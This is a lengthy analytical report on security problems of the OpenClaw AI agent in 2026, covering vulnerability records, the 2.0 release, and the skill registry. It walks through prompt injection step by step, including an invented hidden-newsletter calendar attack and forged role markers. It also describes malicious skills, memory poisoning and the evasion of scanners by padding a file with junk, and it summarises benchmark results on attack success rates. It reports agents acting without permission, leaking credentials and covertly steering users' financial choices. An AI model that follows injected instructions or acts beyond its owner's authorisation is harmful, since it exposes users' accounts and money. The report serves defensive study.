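Advisories and CNNVD records carry different dates. An advisory usually appears along with the fix, whereas CNNVD, judging by a small sample of three entries, seems to add its entry when the flaw receives a CVE record. CNNVD's 6 May entry for the flaw in OpenClaw's sandboxed browser has the same date as the CVE record, as does its 11 May entry for a flaw that allowed lasting changes to OpenClaw's settings. Its 9 April entry, about a missing limit on password guesses, also appears to match a CVE record from that day.

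A CVE record can come weeks after the fix. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41353* (2026), an entry in a European vulnerability database, gives the full sequence for one flaw:

- OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.3.22, a March version.
- The flaw became public on 31 March.
- On 20 April the American security company VulnCheck reserved a CVE number for it.
- The record appeared on 23 April, in the middle of Xinhua's two weeks.

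This serious flaw had a severity score of 8.1. OpenClaw lets owners restrict which browser profiles the agent may use, but an attacker could bypass the restriction and reach accounts in the other profiles. An update had fixed the flaw weeks before it entered the catalogue, so anyone who had kept OpenClaw up to date was already protected.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-41366* (2026) shows a similar delay. The flaw let the model expand its own list of permitted folders and so read any file on the machine. It affected versions before 2026.3.31, but the record appeared only on 27 April. CNNVD's entries also fit this pattern. Vulners, a search engine for vulnerability data, lists one that CNNVD added on 23 April for versions before 2026.3.31.

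The times on the records suggest that VulnCheck published them in batches. CVE-2026-41364, CVE-2026-41366 and CVE-2026-41370 all appeared at 23:24 on 27 April, and CVE-2026-41378 and CVE-2026-41385 at 18:09 the next day. All five concern versions before 2026.3.31. An earlier pair, CVE-2026-32046 and CVE-2026-32049, concerns February versions, and both records date from 00:42 on 21 March.

A dated list of OpenClaw's CVEs, *OpenClaw — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, has no entries from 12 to 19 April and then at least eight on 20 April. OpenClaw's developers had fixed seven of those eight in version 2026.4.2 or earlier. If CNNVD added records on the same schedule, most of its 111 records date from the last nine days of Xinhua's period, after a gap, and were not spread evenly at the average of 7.4 a day.

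The Texas A&M study counted 470 OpenClaw advisories up to 15 April, and the project itself counted 535 up to 30 April. The project therefore published roughly 65 in the second half of the month, though the two totals may not follow exactly the same rules. CNNVD's 111 records are well above 65, which makes sense if many of them were for older flaws.

Xinhua's number is therefore best understood as the number of entries that CNNVD added to its catalogue in two weeks. Nothing suggests that it is wrong, but it is not a count of flaws discovered in those weeks, and it is even further from a count of flaws that users still faced in the latest version. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer who built a public tracker of OpenClaw's advisories, added the fixed version to each entry after researchers warned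 that readers could mistake the totals for unpatched flaws.

CNNVD's total of 111 vulnerabilities has no severity breakdown, so the number of serious ones can only be estimated. A companion list on the same site covers earlier dates, and the two lists together include 60 CVEs published between 31 March and 20 April, of which three are critical, 19 high, 37 medium and one low. If CNNVD's 111 had a similar split, about 40 would be high or critical. This estimate is rough because most of the 60 were published before the period Xinhua covered.

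### Worse code, more scrutiny or late registration

Late registration best explains the timing of the 111 records. By early March OpenClaw had published more than 200 advisories, many without a CVE number. VulnCheck asked the CVE programme for permission to handle 170 of them together. MITRE, which oversees much of the numbering, objected that the procedure was for individual vulnerabilities and could not be used to claim a whole supplier. One OpenClaw maintainer told VulnCheck that GitHub's advisories were "fine at this stage". VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was the wrong format, but the March and April records show that it registered the flaws anyway.

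The registrations were useful because many companies rely on security tools that recognise only CVE numbers, and these can miss a flaw that exists solely as a GitHub advisory. Gooding quotes Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore, who knows of many groups that disregard anything without a CVE. A company relying on these tools could have run a vulnerable February version for a month without a warning. The late records matter most for people who do not update often, and for Chinese companies that built products on an older copy of the code and have to add each fix themselves.

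Scrutiny partly explains why there were hundreds of flaws to register. AISLE, a company that uses an AI system to look for vulnerabilities, says it found 15 of the first 73 in about two weeks. It also says that millions of people were using OpenClaw but very few were auditing it, so there was a lot left to find. The record for CVE-2026-41353 credits "KeenSecurityLab", which appears to be Tencent's Keen Security Lab.

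The attention also brought in many invalid reports. Between 10 January and 30 April, the project received 1,309 reports and closed 746 of them, or 57 per cent, as invalid. Reports that claimed a critical flaw had the highest rejection rate, with 95 of 109 rejected. OpenClaw's blog post says that people reported the agent for running commands, which it is designed to do, and that finding a CVE in such a famous project had become a "career trophy". It also says that incoming reports had fallen significantly over the previous months.

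The project has an interest in calling reports invalid, and its judgement depends on how it expects people to use OpenClaw. It designs the agent for one trusted person, so if a team shares an agent and one member misuses another's access, the project regards that as expected behaviour. A company that gave the agent to a whole department might consider it a security flaw. The rejected reports are therefore not all harmless, although the 535 published ones are a better measure of flaws in the code.

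There is fairly good evidence that the code behind those 535 vulnerabilities was unusually weak. Different adapters shared the same error, the sandbox accepted dangerous settings, and rules based on old flaws found most of the new ones. The rapid release pace probably contributed. Before version 2.0, the project had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, according to OpenClaw's *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*. However, neither university study compares OpenClaw with other agents, so a rival might look just as bad after the same amount of scrutiny.

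Researchers were finding flaws fastest in February, and by the time CNNVD counted its 111 records, the project was publishing advisories more slowly than at any time since the first wave. The evidence does not show a turning point in late April. Xinhua was right that OpenClaw had a great many vulnerabilities, but its figure is weak evidence that they were increasing.

### What OpenClaw 2.0 changed

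OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, is also numbered 2026.8.1. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists security among the many areas the release changed, along with installation, memory, skills and plugins. The release contains more than 16,000 contributions from 933 developers, about half of all the contributions the project had ever merged. That much new code can introduce flaws as well as fix them.

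Several changes address weaknesses that the spring advisories exposed. OpenClaw's security release notes, *v2026.8.1*, describe approvals that apply only to the exact request, session and person that received them. An owner can limit a reusable permission to one precise command in one folder. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw checks that nobody has altered the script since the owner reviewed it. This is much stricter than comparing text with a list, although a script can still call other software that changes later.

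Each session now has one of four levels of access, from read-only to full, and only administrators can grant full access. Removing a device now ends its old connections. A CVE of 31 March, with a severity of 8.1, describes connections that stayed open after the owner had removed the device. OpenClaw also warns owners about allowlist entries that rely on names that can change. According to the notes, a common component grades how reliably a channel identifies its senders, which seems close to the shared check that the Texas A&M study recommended.

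Internet scans kept finding exposed OpenClaw gateways. The setup program now also stops an installation that would put OpenClaw on the network without authentication, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. That should prevent one of the most common mistakes in new installations, but it does not secure existing gateways, such as one set up in February and left unattended.

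Better programming may not stop users from bypassing approval prompts. In an earlier post on its security plans, the project acknowledged that requests arrive faster than people can read them, and that users respond by switching to a mode that approves everything. In version 2.0, sessions with full access run without OpenClaw's approval prompts. The developers are experimenting with a system that requests approval only when a command does not seem to fit the user's task. That could reduce interruptions, but the system would have to infer what the user wanted.

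Upgrading OpenClaw does not automatically tighten existing sessions, which keep their previous settings unless someone chooses a new level for them. OpenClaw also automatically approves some devices on a private network after checking their identity, and owners who want to approve each device themselves have to turn this off.

Help Net Security points to problems with the new shared sessions, which let several people work with one agent. Owners can decide who may read or take part, but the developers say these controls are not a security boundary between users who do not trust each other. The browser panel keeps part of the conversation unencrypted on the computer so that it starts faster, and anyone else with access to that browser profile could read it. Even the new incognito mode sends every message to the model provider, and the person who runs the gateway can watch the conversation live.

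Before the release, the American security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet and confirmed 24 further vulnerabilities, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own post. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. None was critical, a clear improvement on the spring. The audit was not entirely independent, because OpenAI employs OpenClaw's founder and supports the project.

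The flaws had familiar causes. Permissions got lost when an agent passed a task through several steps, the same thing had different names in different parts of the program, and OpenClaw sometimes checked one resource and then used another. A long-running task could keep using access that its owner had withdrawn. Versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, the latter with long-term support, fix every flaw the project considered actionable. Installations still running a version from the spring have none of these fixes.

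## Attacks through messages, web pages and add-on skills

OpenClaw can harm its owner by following malicious instructions in an email, a web page or a skill the owner installed. These attacks don't require a software bug, so they can work even on an up-to-date copy.

### How prompt injection works

Most software keeps commands and data separate. If an email contains the words "delete all my files", the email program only displays them. A language model doesn't have this separation, because it receives the owner's request and the email as parts of one long text.

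Developers add labels to show which parts of a model's input came from the owner, and they train models to give those parts priority. This makes a model more likely to ignore a stranger's instructions, but it does not guarantee that the model will ignore every wording an attacker might try. The labels are also text, so attackers can forge them. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Xi'an Jiaotong University, describes attacks that use fake markers to make the user's instructions and a tool's results hard to tell apart.

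The agent also can't ignore every request it finds in an email. If its owner asks it to arrange a dentist appointment and the clinic writes "please choose another day", the owner wants it to respond. The model has to judge which requests the owner would want it to carry out, and it can judge wrongly.

Suppose a garden centre sends out a newsletter whose last line, in white letters on a white background, asks any AI assistant to put "Buy tulips" in the reader's calendar for Friday. The case is invented and harmless, but the steps are realistic:

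1. **The email arrives.** The owner sees an ordinary newsletter.
2. **The owner asks for a summary of the morning's email.** The gateway checks who is asking and correctly accepts the request.
3. **OpenClaw fetches the messages as plain text.** The hidden line now looks like any other.
4. **The model reads everything together.** It writes the summary, but also a request to add the calendar entry.
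5. **OpenClaw checks whether the agent may use the calendar.** It may, because the owner connected the calendar to manage appointments.
6. **The entry appears.** The owner receives a normal summary and later finds the tulips on Friday's page.

Every check in this example returned the correct result. An attacker could use the same route to request a bank statement instead, although the chance of success depends on the model and the wording.

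In OWASP's terms, the hidden line hijacks the agent's goal, and the unwanted calendar entry is tool misuse. Tool misuse does not always require an attacker. It can also result from ambiguous prompts or excessive permissions, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. For example, an agent told to "tidy up" a mailbox might delete messages the owner wanted to keep.

The effects can also outlast the email. OpenClaw keeps a long-term memory of its owner's preferences, and Wang and colleagues explain that a rule an attacker stores there can influence later tasks even after the original source is gone.

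### Why a malicious skill needs no flaw

A skill is a more direct way to instruct an agent, because the owner has agreed to install it. Wang and colleagues divide a typical skill into three layers: a description of what the skill does and when to use it, the instructions themselves, and supporting material such as scripts and templates. When a task matches the description, the agent reads the instructions and may run the scripts.

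In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's permissions. A malicious skill can therefore use the files, command line and logged-in accounts that the owner gave the agent access to for other purposes.

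*ClawHavoc* (2026), an investigation by the security company Koi, describes how most of the early malicious skills worked. Each had a convincing description, such as a tool for summarising YouTube videos, and a section headed "Prerequisites". On Windows, the user had to download a program in a password-protected archive, which many virus scanners can't look inside. On a Mac, the user had to copy a command from another website and paste it into the Terminal.

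The Mac command downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects passwords, browser data, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The skill itself could contain only text, with the harmful program elsewhere.

Other attackers hid malicious code inside skills that worked. Two skills searched a betting market as promised, but a command around line 180 of the code gave an outsider control of the computer. A supposed weather tool sent the contents of OpenClaw's credentials file to a website.

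Some skills can cause harm without containing a harmful program. Unit 42 found one called money-radar, which offered financial advice to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It made the agent recommend products through links that earned the skill's publisher a commission, though the advice would have looked independent to the agent's owner. The publisher kept the list of about 60 products on an outside website and could change it at any time after the skill was installed.

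### How many malicious skills there were

Security companies began counting malicious skills in early February 2026. VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, reported hundreds on 2 February in *From Automation to Infection* (2026). According to Hackread's *17% of 3rd-Party Add-Ons for OpenClaw Used in Crypto Theft*, the Romanian security company Bitdefender found that 17 per cent of the skills it analysed were malicious, and linked 199 skills to one user. *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese company Antiy, covers the same campaign that Koi studied, and VPNCentral reports Antiy's total. An academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, reported a much lower figure.

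| Date (2026) | Counter | Method | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Koi | Audit of every skill on ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 (12%) |
| By 5 February | Antiy, in VPNCentral | Analysis of packages in one campaign | 1,184, from 12 accounts |
| February | Bitdefender, in Hackread | Share of the skills it analysed | 17% |
| 16 February | Koi | Continued scanning as ClawHub grew | 824 of over 10,700 (8%) |
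| Undated | *ClawdPwned* | Check against OWASP's risk list for language models | 49 "likely malicious" of 2,556 (2%) |

Koi's first count is the best documented. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent to help with the audit and validated every finding. Of the 341 skills, 335 used nearly identical tactics, and Koi downloaded and examined the malware behind them. Koi sells protection against such software, but it published the names of the skills so that others could check them.

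The gap between 2 and 17 per cent probably has several causes. ClawHub was growing quickly while also removing skills, so audits made a week apart could differ. Antiy's total may include several versions of one skill, which would explain why it exceeds Koi's later count.

All these figures count the skills attackers uploaded, including many copies of the same skill. Koi's list includes 28 skills posing as automatic updaters, most with names that differ only in a random ending. None of the figures shows how many people installed a malicious skill.

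The table excludes two figures on badly written skills, which can leak a password even if their authors meant no harm. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found 283 with critical flaws that exposed credentials, according to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Cisco, the American network equipment company, that 26 per cent of about 31,000 agent skills contained at least one vulnerability.

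### The Chinese virus centre's finding

On 22 April, the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center warned that it had found skill packages that could silently install a Trojan and steal sensitive data, according to MLex's *China flags 'OpenClaw' skill packages over malware risk* (2026). A report by state broadcaster CCTV, which Huanqiu republished four days later, includes an explanation from Du Zhenhua, a senior engineer at the centre.

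Du said the packages were counterfeits of normal skills with attackers' code inserted. When the agent used one, the code downloaded a Trojan in the background. The Trojan searched the computer for usernames, passwords and financial information and sent them to the attacker. The owner did not have to paste a command, so the counterfeits were harder to notice than the skills with fake prerequisites.

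CCTV's account is more cautious than Xinhua's May report, which referred to "a large number" of counterfeits. CCTV uses that phrase for all the OpenClaw skill packages online and says technicians found malicious code in some of them. Xinhua may have had other information, but the CCTV report does not support Xinhua's wording.

The centre advised users to inspect a skill's prompts, links and scripts before installing it, and to keep the agent separate from systems they use for work and daily life. A company can practically keep the agent separate, but most of the students and retired people who queued for help installing OpenClaw would not be able to inspect a skill.

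Attackers also impersonated OpenClaw itself. ThaiCERT's *Malicious npm Package “OpenClaw” Distributes GhostLoader Malware to Steal Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a fake installer that someone uploaded to npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, on 3 March. It showed a realistic progress display, then asked for the user's password in a fake Apple window. People had downloaded it more than 180 times by 10 March.

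### What ClawHub's screening catches

ClawHub responded to the February findings by sending skills to VirusTotal, which analyses any package it does not already know (The Hacker News, 2026). ClawHub automatically approves skills with a "benign" verdict, puts warnings on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily, in case a harmless one turns malicious.

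OpenClaw described this as one layer of defence, and its maintainers warned that a cleverly hidden prompt injection might get through. ClawHub also uses a scanner called ClawScan. On 1 June it announced that the chip company NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

Unit 42 tested the result by looking for malicious skills that remained available between February and May, and found five. Two posed as assistants for a share-trading website and used the same fake prerequisites that Koi had described months earlier. ClawHub had passed one and given no verdict on the other.

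A third skill, omnicogg, had its harmful command at the start of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files, and VirusTotal returned a clean result. The security company JFrog publicly identified the skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

The other two were money-radar and letssendit, which got agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency so that its operator could profit from the launch of a new token. Virus scanners look mainly for harmful code, but these skills did their damage through instructions that a legitimate financial tool might also contain. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Five cases are too few to show how often screening fails, especially since Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined.

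Daily scans can also miss attacks when a skill relies on an outside website. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* identified 40 skills that sent users to the same malicious site. An attacker can change such a site without changing the skill, so rescanning the package would find nothing new.

Attackers have since used similar methods against other agents. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, covers a campaign that the company AIR Security disclosed on 27 November. The attackers copied popular skills for Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, kept their normal functions and added a program that steals passwords on Windows.

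AIR Security counted 487 affected code repositories, of which 413 were surviving copies of the malicious skills. Although scanning has improved since the spring, one malicious skill was still on the skills.sh directory on 26 November, where it had passed three separate security checks.

### What users reported and recommended

People who run OpenClaw worry about more than malicious skills. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026), an October study from York University in Canada, examined what users and developers had reported. The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts from January to July on 13 OpenClaw forums on Reddit. Two language models picked out 1,218 that might concern security, and the researchers read these and kept 162. They also kept 180 of the 358 security issues on OpenClaw's GitHub page.

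Two people then independently matched each report to CWE, a standard catalogue of types of software weakness, and a third settled disagreements. One report could contain several weaknesses, so the total came to 521:

| Weakness | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 35.3% | An agent sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission |
| Exposure of information | 18.4% | Badly configured gateways leaked keys and conversations |
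| Injection | 16.7% | A malicious email or document could direct the agent |
| Unsafe execution | 11.7% | A skill collected cloud credentials from developers |
| Stored secrets | 6.7% | Logins and keys sat in ordinary text files |
| Network | 4.2% | A private service accepted connections from the internet |
| Use of resources | 3.5% | A stuck agent used about two million tokens, the units of text that models process, in six hours |
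| Monitoring | 3.5% | No log showed what the agent had done |

Access problems are the most common type on the list, just as gateway flaws are the most common in the project's security advisories. The injection group mostly covers prompt injection on Reddit, but on GitHub it more often covers ordinary failures to check input. Reddit posts account for 63 per cent of the weaknesses because each post tended to mention about two.

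The study counts problems that people feared as well as ones that happened. The Reddit comment quoted in its title describes what a malicious email "could" do, and Akhond and colleagues did not check whether each reported weakness was exploitable. Reddit is blocked in mainland China, so the posts provide little information about Chinese users. All of the posts also predate version 2.0.

The study is most useful in explaining how familiar weaknesses become worse in an agent. For example, a password in a text file is a modest risk if only its owner opens the file. An agent may read the same file while fixing a program and include the password in its reply. The researchers illustrated this with a reconstruction using dummy passwords.

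They also extracted 543 pieces of security advice from 315 Reddit comments and sorted them into seven groups:

- **Limited access (27 per cent).** One user suggested giving the agent a GitHub key that can only propose changes to code.
- **Isolation (17 per cent).** Users recommended a container or virtual machine with no direct access to important files.
- **Monitoring (14 per cent).** A record of the agent's actions helps its owner find out what went wrong.
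- **Checks on skills (12 per cent).** Some users trusted only skills they had written themselves.
- **Protection of credentials (10 per cent).** This includes using separate keys for each service and keeping real passwords out of experiments.
- **Human approval (10 per cent).** The agent has to ask before it changes files, sends messages or takes other risky steps.
- **Network restrictions (10 per cent).** The owner keeps the gateway off the public internet.

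These percentages measure how often people gave each kind of advice, not how well it works. The emphasis still makes sense, because nobody can guarantee that a model will reject every malicious instruction, but an agent without access to the bank statements cannot forward them. Akhond and colleagues argue that developers should build these protections into the agent because users are making up for missing safeguards. Built-in protections would help beginners most, since they are the least likely to read the advice on Reddit.

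### Documented harm in China

There is good evidence that attackers distributed malware to OpenClaw users in China, but little about what happened to the victims. In the clearest case, described in GitLab's *Embedded Malicious Code with vendored remote access trojan*, version 0.0.130 of an OpenClaw package published under the name @qqbrowser contained a Trojan that gave outsiders control of the computer. The name suggests a link to Tencent's QQ Browser. The malicious code came from a 31 March attack on axios, a widely used JavaScript library. GitLab's advisory doesn't give the number of victims.

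ThreatBook's *How a Malicious Plugin Turned OpenClaw Into a Credential Stealer* describes an attack that the Chinese security company's software detected in progress. The user only had to load a skill for it to deliver a Trojan that steals credentials. This is stronger evidence than a malicious listing on ClawHub because the attack reached a computer in use. ThreatBook does not say whether that computer was in China.

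The virus centre's April finding confirms that counterfeit skills were in circulation. Du said they caused losses to users but did not describe a specific case. CyCraft's *Exploiting OpenClaw* covers a fake "DeepSeek-Claw" skill that the security company Zscaler discovered in March. The skill used the name of a Chinese AI company, but its victims did not necessarily live in China.

Other Chinese sources are warnings about possible attacks. According to CGTN (2026), CNCERT/CC said in its 10 March alert that hidden instructions on a web page could trick OpenClaw into leaking sensitive information. A Chinese university warned in a security notice that such a page could also make the agent run malicious commands. Wang and colleagues cite a demonstration by the company Oasis Security in which a malicious web page took over an OpenClaw agent on the visitor's own computer. The demonstration shows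 that such an attack works, but it is not evidence that criminals had carried one out.

CNCERT/CC issued another warning on 9 June, a month after the guidelines. *国家互联网应急中心提醒：部分智能体技能包（Skills）存在越狱和挖矿风险* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reports that some skills openly promised to bypass a model's safety limits or earn money by mining cryptocurrency. Users who installed them risked losing their accounts or becoming involved in money laundering. Unlike users who installed counterfeit skills, these users knew at least part of what they were installing.

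The most serious allegations appear in *Open-Source AI Agents Cause Security Breaches and Financial Harm in China*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. It lists credit card theft, account hijacking, data breaches and deepfake scams involving agents such as OpenClaw. However, the summary is computer-generated and gives no victims, dates or amounts. Card theft and account hijacking are plausible, since the Trojans in counterfeit skills collect the necessary passwords and financial details, but the entry is too vague to confirm any case.

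## Security tests of OpenClaw and its Chinese versions

Whether a malicious instruction causes harm depends partly on the language model, which may refuse it, and partly on the software around the model, which determines what the model can do. Researchers call this software a framework or harness. In 2026, several groups tested how often attacks got past both the model and the harness. The widest test of Chinese products, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, came out in early April from Xidian University in Xi'an and the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom.

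### How the April evaluation worked

The researchers tested OpenClaw and five products built on it: AutoClaw, QClaw, KimiClaw, MaxClaw and ArkClaw. They prepared 205 test cases in 13 categories, which follow the stages of a cyberattack. An attacker gathers information about the target, prepares tools and gets in. The attacker then runs malicious commands, keeps access after a restart, gains administrator rights, hides traces, finds credentials and explores the system. Finally, the attacker moves to other machines, collects data, sends it out or causes damage.

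In most cases, the agent received the malicious request directly, as if from its user. A few cases were less direct. In one, KimiClaw received a code file to review that had instructions hidden in a comment. The evaluation therefore mainly shows what could happen if an attacker gained control of an agent, for example through an exposed gateway.

The paper doesn't define a successful attack. Judging by its examples, the researchers counted an attack as successful when the agent carried out the request, even if no harm followed. They report more than 1,200 rounds of interaction, or roughly one attempt per case for each product. A language model can respond differently to the same request, so some results may be due to chance.

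### The results

The researchers ran OpenClaw with two models. The table shows how many attacks succeeded overall and in three of the categories, with the number of cases in brackets.

| Product | Model | All cases (205) | Finding credentials (14) | Moving to other machines (12) | Sending data out (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QClaw | Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 (55.1%) | 12 (85.7%) | 8 (66.7%) | 12 (80.0%) |
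| AutoClaw | GLM-4.6V | 102 (49.8%) | 8 (57.1%) | 3 (25.0%) | 2 (13.3%) |
| KimiClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 84 (41.0%) | 2 (14.3%) | 8 (66.7%) | 0 |
| ArkClaw | Not given | 61 (29.8%) | 3 (21.4%) | 1 (8.3%) | 2 (13.3%) |
| OpenClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 50 (24.4%) | 4 (28.6%) | 1 (8.3%) | 3 (20.0%) |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 mini | 40 (19.5%) | 0 | 1 (8.3%) | 0 |
| MaxClaw | Not given | 33 (16.1%) | 1 (7.1%) | 0 | 0 |

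Four of the five Chinese products did worse than OpenClaw with either model. The paper's summary table gives slightly lower overall rates, such as 54.85 per cent for QClaw, apparently because the researchers divided by 206 instead of 205.

All the products were weak at refusing requests for information. Two categories, gathering information and exploring the system, contain 43 of the 205 cases, and each agent carried out between 21 and 38 of them. Many of these requests are hard to refuse because the computer's owner might also make them, for example to see its network settings. Excluding these 43 cases does not change the products' ranking, and the success rate then ranges from 7 per cent for MaxClaw to 46 per cent for QClaw.

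Some successes in the more alarming categories were also harmless. One AutoClaw success in the malicious-command category only printed four short pieces of test text. Others were serious, such as one in which OpenClaw displayed a private login key in full. The overall percentages are therefore a better measure of how readily an agent carries out suspicious requests than of how much damage it would do.

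The researchers also grouped the categories by the part of the agent involved, and concluded that QClaw and AutoClaw were relatively good at controlling their tools. Both conclusions depend on faulty totals. For QClaw, the researchers counted 17 successful attacks in 84 cases, but their category results add up to 47. For AutoClaw, they left the exploration category, in which 22 of 29 attacks succeeded, out of the total.

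### The same model in OpenClaw and KimiClaw

The most useful comparison in the evaluation is between OpenClaw and KimiClaw, because both ran on Kimi K2.5. Attacks succeeded in 50 cases on OpenClaw and 84 on KimiClaw. The gap was widest for requests to move to other machines, of which OpenClaw carried out one of 12 (8.3 per cent) and KimiClaw eight (66.7 per cent). Of the 14 requests to prepare attack tools, OpenClaw carried out two and KimiClaw eight.

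Because the model was the same, the researchers attribute the difference to the surrounding software. They suggest that KimiClaw coordinates tools more extensively, continues through more steps and restricts the agent less. That is plausible, but they did not test these features separately. KimiClaw also passes its requests to an OpenClaw gateway, so the two products share a lot of code. Different settings or programs on the test machines could have contributed, since an agent can reach other computers more easily if remote login tools are installed.

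The category had only 12 cases, so each one changes the result by more than eight percentage points. A gap of one against eight is still unlikely to be luck alone. If the products were equally risky, a gap at least this large would occur about once in 100 times by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. But this was the largest gap among 13 categories, so the overall difference of 34 cases is better evidence that KimiClaw was riskier.

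KimiClaw did better than OpenClaw on some measures. It found credentials less often and never sent data out, whereas OpenClaw sent data out in three of 15 cases. A filter on Kimi's website may have helped, because it blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms before they reach the agent.

### Different models in the same framework

Changing the model made less difference in the April evaluation. On OpenClaw, Kimi K2.5 allowed ten more successful attacks than GPT-5.4 mini, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But GPT-5.4 mini rejected all 14 requests for credentials, while Kimi K2.5 carried out four, including a search for passwords in the user's command history. GPT-5.4 mini complied slightly more often with requests to explore the system.

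Two models are too few to show whether the model or the framework generally matters more. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison by running four Chinese models on each of three agents (OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes). Each of its 128 test cases combines an ordinary task with a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent handles during the task, such as a web page or a setup guide.

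They ran every case three times and used GPT-5.4 to judge the results. In a sample of 360 runs, its verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded agreed with fixed, rule-based checks 89.7 per cent of the time. These are the attack success rates, with simple averages added:

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% | 52.2% |
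| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% | 30.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% | 24.3% |
| Average | 55.2% | 33.0% | 42.4% | |

In this test, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of framework, the opposite of what the April results suggest. The averages differ by 43 percentage points between the best and worst models, but by 22 points between the best and worst frameworks. They don't show how much the results depended on the combination of model and framework. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often on OpenClaw as on Nanobot. In one case, the model released newly issued credentials on OpenClaw but refused to on Nanobot.

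The results also show that a model's warnings are not enough to prevent attacks. On OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 flagged a specific security risk in 92 per cent of runs, but attacks succeeded in 55 per cent, so at least some attacks succeeded in runs where the model flagged a risk. A framework can stop such attacks by blocking the harmful action.

Stronger protection in the framework helps some models much more than others. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) compares OpenClaw with SeClaw, a simplified variant with extra defences. SeClaw reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 70 to 22 per cent. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about 22 per cent of the time on every platform, so SeClaw made almost no difference. Part of SeClaw's advantage came from removing features, including the one that loads plugins supplied with skills.

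All this makes it difficult to compare the Chinese products in the April evaluation. QClaw's 55.1 per cent is the result for Tencent's software running with Claude Sonnet 4. But according to the paper, QClaw's integrated model is Kimi 2.5, with DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen as alternatives, so ordinary users may have faced a different level of risk. The test machines may also have differed, since AutoClaw's examples use Windows commands and most of the others use Linux ones.

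The figures are also too old to show which product is safest now. Companies can change a cloud service's model, permissions or filters at any time, and none of the later behavioural tests described here repeats the comparison of all five Chinese products.

### Direct requests and hidden instructions

Direct malicious requests test whether an agent will obey a harmful request from someone who appears to be its user, while hidden instructions test whether it notices that part of an email or web page does not come from its user. Hidden instructions are the more relevant test for someone whose gateway is secure but whose agent reads messages from strangers.

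OpenClaw did fairly well against direct malicious requests in April, when 20 to 24 per cent succeeded, but attacks through hidden instructions succeeded much more often in several later tests. The tests used different models and cases, so the gap does not measure the effect of hiding an instruction. Still, a low success rate for direct requests is little reassurance about hidden ones. A hidden instruction to make a small change to a setting during a job the owner has authorised can be harder to recognise than an open request to steal passwords. Bai and colleagues found that attacks succeeded most often when the agent was setting up connections, credentials and security rules.

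*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from October, is the newest broad comparison and covers seven frameworks and four models. It tested whether outside content could make an agent save a malicious instruction in its memory, settings or skills. This worked on OpenClaw in 65.7 per cent of cases on average. In separate cases where the instruction was already in place, the agent carried out the harmful action 69.2 per cent of the time.

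Those averages are probably too high for OpenClaw, because the researchers selected cases in which attacks had already worked on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without that model's results, the averages fall to about 60 and 62 per cent, though they may still be too high because the cases were chosen using OpenClaw. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, also had a high rate, at 65 per cent in both parts of the test. SeClaw reduced the rates to 13.0 and 10.5 per cent, but it completed only about half of the ordinary tasks, while OpenClaw completed about three-quarters.

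Newer models may resist such attacks better. *HarnessSafe* (2026), published in August, reports an attack success rate of only 5.2 per cent for OpenClaw with GPT-5.6-Sol. It uses a different measure, a conditional success rate, and ran each case once, so its result cannot be used to measure how much OpenClaw improved. With the same model, the rate also varied by framework and was 4.0 per cent in Codex and 16.9 per cent in Claude Code.

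There is less evidence about the changes in OpenClaw 2.0. Bai and colleagues tested version 2026.3.24, from March, so their results do not show whether the stricter approvals introduced in August would have stopped the attacks.

### Reviews of the code and design

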